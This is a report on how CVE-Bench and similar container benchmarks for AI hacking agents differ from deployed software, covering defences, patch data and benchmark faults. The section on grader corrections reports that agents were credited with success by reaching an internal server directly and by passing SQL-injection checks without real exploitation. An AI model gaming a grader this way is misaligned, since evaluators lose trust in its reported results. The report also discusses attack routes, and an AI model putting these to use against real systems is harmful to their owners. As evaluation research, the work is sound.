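# Realism gap between single-service vulnerable containers and deployed software

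## Test containers and production systems: the background

AI developers, government institutes and universities test how well AI agents can break into computer systems. An agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it can run commands, read the output and continue over many steps. In many of these tests, the evaluator takes a version of a program with a publicly known vulnerability, sets it up in a small isolated software package, the target container, and directs the agent to attack it. A copy of the same program that an organisation runs for real users is a deployed instance. Filters, logins and watchful staff may protect a deployed instance, and a target container usually has few of these. But a deployed instance may also have reused passwords and badly maintained neighbouring machines, which give an attacker openings that a target container does not. A high score against target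 containers could therefore overstate or understate what agents would achieve against deployed instances.

### Vulnerabilities, containers and agents

The tests draw on a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). The MITRE Corporation, a US non-profit, maintains it with government sponsorship. NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process*, a page from the US standards institute, dates the programme to 1999. Each entry, also called a CVE, pairs an identifier with a description of the type of flaw, the vendor and the affected code. For many entries, NIST's National Vulnerability Database adds a severity score out of ten and a list of affected versions. The CVE Program's *Terminology* defines a vulnerability as a flaw in a software, firmware, hardware or service component that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. A reader can learn from a CVE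 entry which versions of a program have the flaw, but not who runs them or what protects them.

CVE-2024-4223, for example, is a flaw in Tutor LMS, a WordPress plugin for online courses. In versions up to 2.7.0, several of the plugin's functions fail to check whether the sender of a request has permission to make it, so a person with no account can add, change or delete data. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) uses this flaw in one of its tests for agents.

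Single-service test targets run vulnerable software in containers. A container, as Docker's *What is a container?* explains, is an ordinary process that runs in isolation, with its own files and its own view of the network. It starts from an image, which is a read-only package of the program and the files it needs. *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security* (Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2017) advises that an image should hold only what the application requires. Everything else comes from the kernel, the core of the operating system, which the container shares with the machine it runs on. A virtual machine, by contrast, imitates a whole computer and boots its own kernel. Sharing a kernel makes containers light and quick to start, but it also means that some of the defences around a program in a container depend on the host machine and how its owner has configured it.

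Companies also run production software in containers, often many on one rented virtual machine. A test and a production system can share the same packaging and the same vulnerable program, but they differ in what surrounds that program.

Starting an agent's attack on a target container takes little more than a written instruction. Zhu and colleagues give the agent the website's address and a list of up to eight goals, any one of which counts as success. The goals include making the site unresponsive, creating a file where users should not be able to create one, copying a particular database table and logging in as the administrator. The instruction forbids attacks on any other address or port and brute-force password guessing. The agent then issues a command, reads the result and chooses the next command, for up to 30 rounds.

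In the one-day setting, the evaluator gives the agent the public description of the vulnerability at the start. In the zero-day setting, the agent gets the address and the goals and has to find a flaw itself. This is a loose use of "zero-day", which ordinarily means a flaw that the software's maker has not yet had time to fix. The flaw in a zero-day test is already public, but the evaluator doesn't tell the agent about it.

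### One request to a production system

Suppose a college runs its course website on WordPress with the flawed plugin, and an attacker sends the site a single web request designed to delete course records. Organisations have different layers of defence and arrange them differently, but at a well-protected site the request would pass through most of the following layers.

The hostile request first reaches an ordinary firewall at the network edge, which allows some kinds of connection and blocks the rest. According to eSecurity Planet's *Web Application Firewall (WAF) Explained*, the firewall usually blocks everything except port 80 and perhaps port 443, the numbered channels that carry web traffic. This stops an attacker from connecting directly to the college's database, but it doesn't stop a hostile request that arrives as web traffic, as this one does.

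A reverse proxy sits behind the edge, where it receives requests and passes them to the application server. According to MDN's *Proxy servers and tunneling*, operators use reverse proxies to spread load over several machines, decrypt traffic, cache popular pages and sometimes authenticate users. University of Tartu's *Reverse Proxy* lists a security benefit first, which is that outsiders never connect directly to the application server. A plain reverse proxy still forwards hostile requests along with all the others.

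The next component is the web application firewall (WAF), which inspects web requests and blocks those that look like attacks. *Web Application Firewall*, from the web security foundation OWASP, describes a WAF as a set of rules that generally cover common attacks such as SQL injection, in which the attacker hides database commands in something like a form field. A WAF lets a request through unless it matches a rule. MITRE ATT&CK's *Exploit Protection* (2019) recommends WAFs for public-facing programs because they stop matching exploits from reaching the application.

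How much a WAF catches depends heavily on its settings. OWASP's free Core Rule Set has four "paranoia levels", and OWASP CRS's *What are the Paranoia Levels?* warns that the higher ones also block some legitimate traffic. Level 1 is the default. According to OWASP CRS's *Migrating CRS 3 to 4 Part 4 Scoring* (2026), version 4 moved many rules to higher levels, so a site that upgrades and stays at level 1 may no longer detect some attacks it detected before. Two organisations that both report having a WAF may therefore have quite different protection. These settings may not matter to the college's attacker, because a request that exploits a missing permission check can look much like one from a real administrator, and a rule written to catch SQL commands would not match it.

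The login layer keeps people without an account from using the functions behind it, but it doesn't protect against flaws in public pages or in the login code itself. D-Tale, a tool for viewing data, had a secret key written into its configuration (CVE-2024-3408), which let an attacker forge the cookie that marks a visitor as logged in. The Tutor LMS flaw bypasses the login more simply, because the check that should have rejected the request is missing. A separate login at the reverse proxy, in front of the whole site, would have stopped the attacker. The college could easily add one for an internal tool, but it can hardly do so for a public course catalogue.

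Hardening matters most once the request reaches the application and the vulnerable code runs. Hardening means changing the configuration to remove or restrict what an attacker could use. An administrator can delete unneeded plugins, run the program under an account with few rights, or limit its system calls, which are the requests a program makes to the kernel. Chandramouli and colleagues describe lists of allowed and forbidden system calls for each container, where the forbidden calls include those that reboot the host. Such limits confine an attacker who has taken over the program and wants to go further, but they do not stop one who only wants the program to delete records, because deleting records is part of its normal work.

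The attacker's commands next reach the database, which rejects any that the application's account isn't permitted to run. In a careful set-up, the attacker therefore cannot reach another department's tables. The command to delete course records still succeeds, because the application is allowed to delete them and the database cannot distinguish the attacker's command from a teacher's.

Along the way, the proxy, the WAF and the application write log entries. These logs help defend the system only when a person or monitoring software reads them and someone acts, for instance by blocking the attacker's address or restoring the records. OWASP's *A09:2021* (2021), an entry in the foundation's list of the ten main web risks, states that breaches cannot be detected without logging and monitoring. Even good monitoring may come too late for an attack that takes one request, but it has a better chance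 against an intruder who needs fifty attempts or stays for a week. The 2025 edition of the OWASP entry, reproduced by myctrl.tools, counts only 723 CVEs in this category, so tests built from CVEs will seldom cover logging and monitoring failures.

### The same request in a target container

In the test that Zhu and colleagues built from the Tutor LMS flaw, one container runs WordPress with the plugin and a second runs the database. The agent sends its request straight to the WordPress port, without passing through a perimeter firewall, reverse proxy or WAF. (Some of the other targets include an auxiliary server such as Nginx, which can act as a reverse proxy.) The WordPress login remains because it is part of the application, and the vulnerable code and the database work just as they would at the college.

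Nobody reads the logs either, so an agent can fail twenty times in a row, however noisily, without anyone blocking its address. A grader replaces the defender. This program runs beside the application and records break-ins without hindering them. It checks whether the agent has reached one of its goals, for example by testing whether the site still responds and whether the contents of a certain table have changed.

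The test setup also removes some of an attacker's usual opportunities. Zhu and colleagues set random strings as the administrator and database passwords, so an agent cannot get in with a password leaked elsewhere. The rules prohibit access to any address other than the target's. There are no employees to deceive, although the evaluators simulate a victim when the flaw requires one. The agent also does not have to find the site, because the instruction includes its address.

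### Three questions for one score

People may use a score from such a test to judge whether the agent can exploit the tested bug, whether it can compromise a particular deployed instance, or how many deployed instances an attacker could compromise in total.

A target container directly tests whether the bug can be exploited, within the limits on time and goals that the evaluator sets. Against a deployed instance, the exploit also has to get through whatever defences the organisation has, and the organisation must still be running a vulnerable version. But an attacker who wants to get into the college does not need the Tutor LMS flaw, and could use another bug or a stolen password instead.

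In the simplest case, the expected number of compromised instances is *N* × *p*, where *N* is the number of vulnerable copies an attacker can reach and try, and *p* is the average chance of success against each. A single target is not enough to determine either number. An unreliable exploit for popular software can do far more damage than a reliable one for software that few people run. With invented figures, an exploit that works on 5 per cent of 20,000 reachable copies yields 1,000 break-ins, while one that works on 90 per cent of ten copies yields nine.

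An attacker needs automation to try every copy, and security teams already assess this separately. CERT/CC's *Automatable (SSVC)* is part of a scheme for deciding which vulnerabilities to fix first. An analyst marks a vulnerability as automatable if an attacker could reliably automate four steps: finding targets, preparing the exploit, delivering it and making it work. The analyst may answer "no" because network scans cannot find the component, common security configurations block the delivery channel, or address randomisation, a memory protection, makes the exploit unreliable. The answer may also be "no" because a human must direct the preparation of the exploit for each target. A capable agent could weaken that last obstacle by adapting the exploit without human direction.

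CERT/CC tells analysts to take widely deployed defences into account. VulnCheck's *Automating SSVC* uses a quicker rule based on the standard severity ratings. It counts a vulnerability as automatable if it is not a memory-corruption flaw and an attacker can exploit it over the network with low complexity, no account and no user action. This rule is easy to apply to thousands of CVEs, but it depends only on the properties of the bug, so the result is the same whether every copy of the software sits behind a strict WAF or none does.

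The US government has begun to set patching deadlines on similar lines. In June 2026 CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, ordered civilian agencies to rank vulnerabilities by whether the affected system is publicly exposed, whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw, whether they can automate the exploit and how much control it gives them. Agencies have three days to fix a flaw that meets all four criteria. At one large agency that CISA analysed, 1 per cent of vulnerabilities fell into the three-day group and 60 per cent could wait for the next system upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. Exposure depends more on the particular organisation than the other criteria do, but a target container fixes it in advance because the agent can always reach the container.

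### Why evaluators use small containers

The labor required is a large part of why evaluators do not build more realistic test environments. Zhu and colleagues typically needed 5 to 24 hours of skilled work to set up one vulnerable application and reproduce its exploit. For the 40 vulnerabilities in their benchmark, that comes to roughly 200 to 960 hours, not counting the work of adding a proxy or a second machine. Running the tests afterwards cost less than two dollars per attempt on average with the models they used.

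Containers also make attempts repeatable. Containers started from the same image always begin with the same files, so an evaluator can give two agents the same target or give one agent five tries at it. A live website changes from week to week, and the experiment ends if its owner patches the flaw.

Testing in containers is also safer. Agents in these tests may crash the site or alter as much of the database as they can, which no hospital or bank would allow on the system it depends on. A container confines the damage, and the evaluator deletes the container afterwards. This protection is limited because containers on one machine are separated only by the kernel they share. Docker describes virtual machines as more strongly isolated, so evaluators of very capable agents have a reason to run the containers inside one.

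Scoring is also easier in a test container. The evaluator knows where the secret table is and what it contained before the attack, so the grader can check by simple comparison whether the agent read or changed it. On a live system, someone would have to infer this from the traces the attack left, and Zhu and colleagues note that researchers have found no general method for detecting attacks.

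## What the test containers include and leave out

Zhu and colleagues published the files that build every target in CVE-Bench. The files list the software in each container, the accounts, many of the passwords and the connections between containers, so a reader can check what an agent faced. The files mostly match the paper, but a few of the differences affect how hard the tests are.

### How the 40 targets came about

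Zhu and colleagues considered every CVE published between 1 May and 14 June 2024. They kept flaws in free, open-source web applications if the flaws had a severity score of at least 9.0 out of 10. They excluded flaws that exist only on one platform, such as Windows, and flaws they could not reproduce. This left 40 flaws, 11 of them in WordPress or its plugins. The other 29 are in software such as business applications, monitoring tools, a mail server and several programs for running language models.

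These rules bias the sample towards bugs that are easy to exploit. A critical rating partly reflects ease of exploitation, so the list will include few flaws that need luck or unusual access. Dropping the irreproducible ones also removes bugs that an expert couldn't reproduce given hours to try. Solving a quarter of CVE-Bench is therefore a smaller achievement than solving a quarter of all critical bugs, because people had already exploited the bugs in CVE-Bench.

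"Single-service" is a slightly loose name for these targets. In the build files of an early version, 13 targets have one container, 18 have two and nine have between three and five, not counting the container the agent runs in. The usual pair is an application and its database. The extras include an Nginx server in front of one application, a dummy mail server and, in three targets, the database administration tool phpMyAdmin. The largest target, for Netflix's job-running tool Genie, has five containers, including two Hadoop data systems labelled "prod" and "test". None of the 40 files lists a firewall.

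The original experiments used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. With five attempts per target, the best agents broke into 13 per cent of the targets in the zero-day setting and 25 per cent in the one-day setting.

### The course website, piece by piece

The Tutor LMS test (CVE-2024-4223) needs little besides WordPress and its database. Zhu and colleagues installed version 2.7.0 of the plugin and put the grader in the same container as WordPress. The MySQL 8.0 database loads its data from a prepared file at startup. The agent's instruction includes the name and password of an ordinary instructor account, which the agent may have to create.

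A college's live site would have a good deal more. The table lists common additions and their likely effect on this particular bug.

| A live site might add | Effect on this bug |
|---|---|
| Automatic plugin updates | Removes it, because the flaw affects versions only up to 2.7.0 |
| A separate login in front of the whole site | Stops outsiders, but also shuts out prospective students |
| Address limits on the administration pages | Probably stops it, since the authors' exploit goes through those pages; awkward if teachers work from home |
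| A WAF rule written for this CVE | Stops it, if the operator has installed the rule |
| A WAF with general rules only | Probably none, because the request can look like an administrator's |
| A network firewall or plain reverse proxy | None, because both let web requests through |
| Memory protections | None, because the bug involves no memory error |
| A database account with few rights | None for course records, which the plugin must be able to change |
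| Logging and alerts | Too late for a single request, but may catch an agent that probes the site first |
| Backups | Do not prevent the damage, but let the college undo it |
| More plugins, or other sites on the same server | None on this bug, but they give an attacker other ways in |

Most of the defences that a well-run site would add make no difference here, and updating the plugin matters far more than any of the others. Success against this container is therefore good evidence about deployed instances that still run version 2.7.0 or older, but no evidence about updated ones.

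However, the grader counts any change to the table of posts as damage, so altering one post scores as highly as deleting them all. A college with last night's backup would hardly notice one altered post but might take a day to recover from the deletion.

This example shouldn't be taken as typical of the other 39 tasks, because some of their containers leave out defences that could change the result. At least nine of the tasks involve SQL injection, which general WAF rules are designed to catch. In four others, the paper's own exploit makes the web server send a request to an address it should not contact, which a firewall that blocks outgoing connections might well stop.

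### Other ways of building a target

Vulhub is a public collection of similar vulnerable environments. A user downloads it, opens the folder for a flaw and starts the environment with one Docker command. Each folder also contains instructions for reproducing the exploit. An agent that can read them gets far more help than it would from the short public description that CVE-Bench provides in its one-day setting.

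BountyBench (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on detecting, exploiting and patching flaws in complex systems. In *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks*, David and Gervais (2026) rate BountyBench as more realistic than their own benchmark, for which they wrote 20 miniature targets, each 15 to 44 lines long with one main flaw.

CyberGym, a 2025 benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, doesn't use a network service. The agent reads the source code of an open-source program and writes an input meant to crash the program, so the test includes no proxies or logins. The evaluators build the program with error detectors that halt it when a memory error occurs. An attacker who can cause a crash may still be far from controlling the machine.

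| | CVE-Bench | Vulhub | BountyBench | CyberGym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Web application | One environment per flaw | Complex software systems | Program that reads the agent's input |
| Reverse proxy | Nginx in one target | Not established | Not established | Not applicable |
| WAF | None | Not established | Not established | Not applicable |
| Login | In at least 24 of 40 targets | Varies by program | Not established | Not applicable |
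| Logging and monitoring | A grader records results; nobody responds | Nobody responds | Nobody responds | Nobody responds |
| Other hosts | Helper services, which the agent may not attack | Not established | Not established | None |
| Real users | None, though scripts play victims | None | None | None |
| Non-default configuration | Yes, in several targets | Not established | Not established | Yes, error detectors |

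"Not established" means the feature may or may not exist. Vulhub and BountyBench each cover many programs, and one target's settings are a poor guide to another's.

Some benchmarks include defenses or connected services that others omit. In part of *PACEbench* (2025), the vulnerable application can be reached only through a web application firewall (WAF). *CVE-Factory* (2026) presents LiveCVEBench, whose targets consist of several connected services. It argues that real deployments look like this and that agents should have to reason about how components interact. That is a fair argument for complexity, but extra containers don't add defenses by themselves. The Genie target in CVE-Bench, for example, has five containers and no filter in front of any of them.

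### What makes the containers easier than deployed software

Every CVE-Bench target contains at least one flaw that a person has exploited, so the agent can be sure there is something to find. Its instructions are to continue until it has carried out one of the listed attacks. An attacker who picks a college at random doesn't know whether it runs a given plugin, or which version. That attacker has to decide when to give up, and will often waste the effort.

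The agent also starts with information that an outsider might have to work for. According to the public instructions from Zhu and colleagues, each task can supply the address, the role the attacker plays, an ordinary user's name and password, the administrator's user name and, where needed, advice on how to use the program. Anyone can get an ordinary account on a site with open registration, but getting one on a company's internal payroll system may be the hardest part of an attack.

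The test setup also includes feedback on whether an exploit has worked. Zhu and colleagues told AutoGPT, one of the three agents they tested, to stop only when the grader confirmed success. Attackers on live systems often have to infer success from slow responses or odd error messages, and may abandon an attack that is working.

Some targets also have insecure internal configurations. In at least five, the build files connect the application to its database as root, the account with full rights over every table, so database permissions don't confine an attacker who gains control of the application's queries. Another target runs the chat program Lobe Chat in development mode. A target for LoLLMS, a web interface for language models, has access to the channel that controls Docker on the host machine, so a break-in could spread beyond the container. All three arrangements make the targets weaker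 than a well-run system, though careless administrators use them in deployed systems too.

A software library is code that other programs use, and it doesn't normally listen on a network, so Zhu and colleagues had to invent a deployment for flaws in libraries. Two of the targets contain libraries with real CVEs, one for running language models and one for reading the details of e-books. The evaluators wrote a small web service around each that accepts a file from anyone and passes it to the vulnerable code. A deployed program might use the same library only on files its own staff had chosen, and then an outsider could not reach the flaw.

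The scripted victims are also compliant. In one target, which involves a tool that installs websites as desktop applications, the victim script installs the site at almost any address the agent submits. A real employee might ask who had sent the link.

It is less clear that familiarity with published bugs makes the containers easier than deployed software. *CVE-Factory* reports that nearly all the models it tested did worse on CVEs that appeared after the model's release, and suggests that the models may have met the older ones in training. This matters a great deal for measuring skill at unfamiliar bugs, but less for comparing containers with deployed software, because a model that remembers an article about a bug can use it just as well against a deployed instance. Memorised test passwords, however, would work only in the test. The early build files had them in plain text on a public website,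 but the current version generates new ones when the containers start.

### What makes them harder

An attacker on the open internet can try stolen, reused and default passwords. CVE-Bench bans brute-force guessing, and its slides list "complex passwords" among the standards for building a target. Some early build files don't meet that standard. The script for SeaCMS, a content management system, sets both the administrator's name and password to "admin", and the mail server Stalwart has an administrator whose password is "password". An agent that tried obvious passwords might have got in, though it is unclear whether a single correct guess would have broken the ban on brute force.

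Other designers leave weak passwords in on purpose. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) adds 20 tasks under the same zero-day conditions as CVE-Bench, and some of its medium-difficulty tasks may require the agent to guess a default password. Evaluators can choose whether to use random passwords, since containers work just as well without them.

The agent may attack only the named port, which excludes neighbouring systems from the test. Three targets include phpMyAdmin, which a real intruder would try early because it gives direct access to the data, but the agent is not allowed to attack it. Zhu and colleagues' slides describe web applications as an entry point for deeper attacks, but their test does not cover those attacks.

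Besides the limit of 30 rounds, the tests also stop any command from running for more than 120 seconds. Average attempts lasted between about four minutes and an hour, depending on the agent and the setting, while an attacker targeting a particular company can keep going for weeks. These limits probably prevented some successes, since Zhu and colleagues list insufficient exploration among the common reasons for failure.

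CVE-Bench also withholds source code from the agent, although it includes only open-source applications. Anyone planning to attack the college could download Tutor LMS and read its code. David and Gervais measured the effect of source access by running three models, in five arrangements of one or more agents, against each of their 20 targets with and without the code, for a total of 600 runs. The agents identified the flaw and confirmed it with a working exploit in 67.0 per cent of runs with the code and 32.7 per cent without it. On a target with a privileged password written into the program, they succeeded in 73.3 per cent of runs with the code and in none without it.

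Those programs were tiny. An agent can read 40 lines at once, but it has to search a large application like WordPress for the relevant function, so having the code could help much less there. Even so, withholding the code probably makes CVE-Bench harder than attacking the same software in use.

A freshly built target also offers fewer alternative ways in than a site with 20 plugins and ten years of old pages, though it may still have some. In the test for CVE-2024-37831, a flaw in a payroll program, Zhu and colleagues gave AutoGPT a description of one SQL injection. The agent found a different one in the login form and used it to log in as the administrator. This counted as a success because the grader checks only the result, not how the agent achieved it. Over five attempts, AutoGPT did better across the benchmark without the descriptions than with them, apparently because it was free to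 find easier bugs.

The grader can also score an agent too low. It recognises eight kinds of attack, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that does some other harm gets no credit.

Several of these handicaps are only rules or settings that an evaluator could change in an afternoon by raising the step limit, permitting guessing or providing the source code. Adding the missing defences would take much longer, because someone would have to install and tune a WAF for each application and check that the site still works behind it.

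### The test server that agents could reach directly

One of CVE-Bench's eight goals is to make the website's server send a request to another server that is off limits. The grader used to check only whether the second server had received a request, not who had sent it, so it counted some early attempts as successes even though they were not break-ins.

In trial runs, an agent based on GPT-4o was repeatedly credited with exploiting CVE-2024-32986, a fairly complex task that requires the attacker to build a malicious website. Zhu, Kellermann and Kang report in *CVE-Bench v2.0* that the agents had contacted a second server directly over the Docker network, which the grader recorded as a successful attack. The researchers then changed the server to accept traffic only from the web application. The change affected three tasks, and agents' success rates fell by up to 10 per cent.

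The fault arose because Docker had put the agent and the internal server on the same network, so the agent could reach the server directly. On a real network, attackers can't reach the internal server from outside, so they use a website to send requests on their behalf. *CyberEvolver* (2026) gives the same account of the fault and uses a later version, 2.1.0, for its own experiments. That version also replaced a file-upload goal with remote code execution, which requires the agent to run its own commands on the server, so scores from different versions don't measure quite the same thing.

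A second correction had a larger effect. In nine tasks involving SQL injection, the grader looked in the database log for a command that makes the database pause. An agent could pass by putting the command in a part of a query that the database never executed. Zhu and colleagues now require the agent to extract data, and success rates fell by up to 32.5 per cent. That figure can't be percentage points on the whole benchmark, because the nine tasks make up only 22.5 per cent of it, so it must be either a relative fall or a fall within some subset of the tasks.

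Smaller faults were fixed at the same time. In two targets, the grader had counted a failed login as a successful one, and the payroll program had let visitors open the administrator's page without logging in. All these errors favoured the agents, so the original scores of 13 and 25 per cent may well have been too high even as measures of success against containers.

### Default settings are not always the soft case

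Several CVE-Bench targets don't fit the expectation that a test container runs software with its default settings and is therefore always easier to attack than a deployment that a careful administrator has secured.

The test container for D-Tale, a data-viewing tool whose login cookie an attacker can forge, includes a settings file that switches the login on. Zhu and colleagues had to add this file because the forgery matters only if the tool asks visitors to log in. Without it, there is no login to get past, and an attacker can still use the other part of the flaw to run code, so the test is, if anything, a little harder than attacking the default setup.

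Three tasks use the same version of LoLLMS, so one exploit might have solved them all. To keep the tasks separate, Zhu and colleagues switched on code execution in one of them and restricted or disabled a settings function in all three. Switching on code execution gives the agent an opening it would not otherwise have, while the restrictions remove openings that an attacker could use against an ordinary copy of that version.

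The clearest case is CVE-2024-34340, a flaw in the network-monitoring tool Cacti (severity score 9.1) that can let an attacker log in as the administrator. According to comments in the build files, the flaw works only with version 5.4 or older of PHP, the language Cacti is written in, and copies that old are hard to find. The test's author instead installed PHP 8 and altered Cacti's code to behave as it does on the old version.

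Even that wasn't enough. Cacti stores a scrambled form of each password, called a hash, and the attack works only if the administrator's hash has an unusual form: "0e" followed by nothing but digits. The author therefore chose a password to fit. The hash in this test has 32 characters, each of which can take 16 values, ten of them digits. For a random password, the chance of a suitable hash is

(1/16)² × (10/16)³⁰ ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁹,

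or about one in 340 million.

Breaking into this container shows that an agent understands an obscure bug, but it is almost no evidence that the agent could break into the Cacti servers that organisations actually run. Hardly any of those servers could have both a very old version of PHP and one of these rare passwords. Counting every server with the affected version of Cacti as vulnerable would make *N* very large and *p* very close to zero.

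## How well deployed software is defended: surveys and scans

Most figures on deployed software have some form of the Cacti problem, in which a count of vulnerable versions is a poor guide to how many servers an attacker could enter. Internet-wide scans reach millions of machines but detect only what each one exposes to outsiders. Security companies can inspect systems from the inside, but only their customers' systems. Breach records describe real intrusions but omit those that nobody noticed.

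### Filters and proxy networks

WAFs are hard to count from outside because a site behind one looks much like any other until a request breaks a rule. The best available figures are therefore for large commercial proxy networks, which are easier to count because a site that uses one has a public address belonging to the network.

On 30 December 2025, 74.5 per cent of websites used none of the proxy services covered by W3Techs' *Usage statistics and market shares of reverse proxy services* (2025), a daily updated survey of web technology. Cloudflare, the largest service, served 20.9 per cent of all websites. By 16 July 2026 it served 23.9 per cent of all websites, or 83.9 per cent of those with a known proxy service, according to W3Techs' *Comparison of the usage statistics of Cloudflare for websites* (2026). These two shares imply that about 28.5 per cent of websites used a known proxy service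 and 71.5 per cent did not.

A majority of popular sites use content delivery networks, which are proxy networks that also keep copies of pages close to visitors. Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026) found this in *Detecting Bot Detection* by taking a list of the million most popular domains, finding working addresses for 893,411 of them and checking which company's network each address belonged to. The result doesn't contradict W3Techs, because the web has many small sites that never make such a list. *You Get What You Sample* (2026), a paper on how researchers choose which websites to study, separates prevalence (how many sites have a problem) from impact (how much harm it does). The whole-web figure is the relevant one for an attacker who will take any site, while the popular-site figure is a better guide to where a break-in would affect many people.

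Neither figure counts WAFs directly. The figures may be too high because a site can join a proxy network for speed and leave the filter off or on a loose setting. They may also be too low because W3Techs tracks commercial services and would miss WAFs that companies run on their own premises. How much an enabled WAF stops is a separate question that needs experiments.

Gundelach and colleagues visited 10,000 popular sites with four browser set-ups to test whether the sites block automated visitors. A version of Chromium that runs without a visible window met some kind of block on 15 per cent of visits, compared with 7 per cent for the other set-ups. Sites on Cloudflare had the highest block rate, at 37 per cent. But three quarters of the blocks that affected only the windowless browser were due to its headers, the short text with which a browser identifies itself. A program can send any headers,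 so blocks of this kind would not stop a capable agent for long.

Sites that block a researcher's crawler tend to drop out of survey results, which makes the web look less well defended than it is. Gundelach and colleagues reviewed 81 web-measurement papers and found that 83 per cent never discussed this blocking.

### How long known flaws stay open

For the college with the Tutor LMS plugin, updating mattered more than any other defence. The data on patching are better than the data on filters. Most of them concern the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, the US agency CISA's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, an annual study that pools records from almost a hundred contributors, has figures for whole organisations. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes the more than one billion records that Qualys,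 a vulnerability-scanning company, gave to Verizon. The records span four years, and each covers one copy of a flaw on one machine.

| Measure, for flaws on CISA's list | 2025 | 2024 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws that organisations had fully fixed | 26% | 38% | Verizon |
| Median time to fix a flaw fully | 43 days | 32 days | Verizon |
| Copies still open 28 days after listing | 35% | 27% | Abbasi |
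| Median time from detecting a copy to fixing it | 9 days | 9 days | Abbasi |

The nine-day and 43-day figures probably differ because they measure different things. Suppose a college runs ten copies of a program. Staff fix nine of them in the first week and find the tenth, on a forgotten server, in the sixth. The typical copy was fixed within days, but the college was exposed for six weeks. The longer figure matters more if an attacker is targeting this particular college, because the attacker needs only the tenth copy. The share of copies fixed is a better guide to the number of break-ins across the internet.

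Every target container is unpatched by design. By Abbasi's figures, an exploit that worked on every unpatched copy would still work on about a third of all copies four weeks after CISA listed the flaw. It would keep working on about 9 per cent, or 47 million copies, which he describes as having no fix in prospect. A container score therefore greatly overstates the share of deployed copies an agent could exploit, though a very large number would remain vulnerable.

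The number of copies to fix rose from 295.8 million to 527.3 million, and organisations fixed more of them than ever before, so the decline from 2024 to 2025 doesn't mean that staff became slower. They fixed 12.1 per cent before CISA had listed the flaw.

Qualys's records cover organisations that pay for a vulnerability scanner, which are presumably better at patching than a shop with one web server and no security staff. But the records also include internal machines, which an outsider can't reach and which administrators may reasonably patch later. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026), based on that company's own scanning records, reports that more than half of affected machines remained unfixed in nearly every product category, and that development tools were the worst. Both companies sell products for this problem, so they have a reason to choose alarming measures.

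Scans of the open internet avoid the customer bias. Censys, a company that scans all public addresses, reports in *Why Are WordPress Sites Still Running EOL PHP?* that over 70 per cent of the WordPress sites it looked at ran outdated versions of PHP, the language WordPress is written in, and only 14 per cent had the latest WordPress patch. The second figure can mislead, because almost every site is behind on the day after a release. An old version number also doesn't prove that a flaw is present, because Linux distributors often repair an old version without changing its number.

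Scanners usually still have to rely on the version number a machine reports. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that warns network owners about vulnerable machines, labels many machines as vulnerable based on that number and does not attack them to check. Shadowserver's *CRITICAL* describes this method for several products.

CVE-2024-4577, a PHP flaw from 2024, shows how far off such counts can be. On 9 June 2024, three days after the patch came out, Censys found about 458,800 servers that might be vulnerable, most of them in the United States, followed by Germany. Censys warned that this was probably an overestimate, because the attack needs PHP to run in a particular mode that a scan can't detect. Criminals were soon using the flaw to spread ransomware to any server they could find. Cybersecurity Dive reported that compromised machines peaked at 962 in China and 39 in the United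 States. Together, these peaks are equal to about 0.2 per cent of the Censys count, and most of the compromised machines were in China, not in the United States, where most of the listed servers were. The victim count covers one ransomware campaign and may have missed some of its victims. Even so, the version scan was evidently a poor guide to *N*, the number of vulnerable copies within reach, and multiplying 458,800 by a container success rate would have given an estimate that was far off.

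### Settings, passwords and privileges

Settings are harder to measure than versions. One indirect measure is a website's security headers, which tell a visitor's browser to refuse certain risky actions. *Securing the Web* (2024) graded the headers of the 10,000 most popular sites and gave 55.66 per cent an F. Computer security websites also scored poorly, averaging 31.89. These headers mainly protect visitors, for instance from a page that hides a malicious button over a real one, and do not stop an attacker who sends requests straight to the server. A bad grade suggests that nobody has gone through the settings, but it is weak evidence about the server itself.

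Exposed administration pages leave clearer traces after attackers compromise them. cPanel and WHM are control panels that hosting companies and their customers use to manage websites. Attackers targeted them in at least two campaigns in 2026. Censys' *The cPanel Situation Is…* counted 8,859 machines with publicly listed folders where ".sorry" had been added to the end of file names. Of these, 7,135 ran cPanel or WHM. The count omits victims whose folders are not public, and it doesn't show how many panels are exposed in total. At least several thousand were within reach of strangers, whereas CVE-Bench puts its own panels off limits.

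Weak passwords last a long time after someone has found them. Verizon tracked security problems in the cloud accounts of outside suppliers. Suppliers took almost eight months to resolve half of the weak passwords and excessive permissions. Within a month, they resolved half of the problems with multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, but only 23 per cent of suppliers fixed every case. The data cover only problems that somebody had already detected, so they show how long weak passwords last, not how common they are. A container with a random administrator password does not reproduce the months in which a weak password remains in use.

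Internet scans can't measure the privileges of production containers. A scanner receives only the program's replies, which don't show whether the program runs as root or which system calls the kernel will accept from it. Only software installed inside the organisation can check this, and the companies that sell such software have data only on their own customers, who have at least thought about the problem. Any published share of over-privileged containers therefore needs the same caution as the Qualys figures. It is also harder to interpret, because a container running as root may or may not have other restrictions.

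### How intruders first get in

Breach records show which openings attackers actually use. The 2026 Verizon study covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries, over roughly the year to autumn 2025. Verizon excluded staff errors and misuse by insiders, which left 19,905 breaches for its analysis of how intruders got in. The most common way in was exploiting a vulnerability (31 per cent), followed by phishing (16 per cent) and the abuse of passwords or other credentials (13 per cent). According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), this was the first time in the study's 19 years that stolen credentials were not in first place. The data predate the recent surge in AI-assisted vulnerability research, so AI is unlikely to explain the change, and slow patching is a better explanation.

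For colleges and schools, the figures were 34 per cent for vulnerabilities, 22 per cent for phishing and 8 per cent for credentials. Target containers therefore imitate the most common way into these institutions, but most intruders got in another way.

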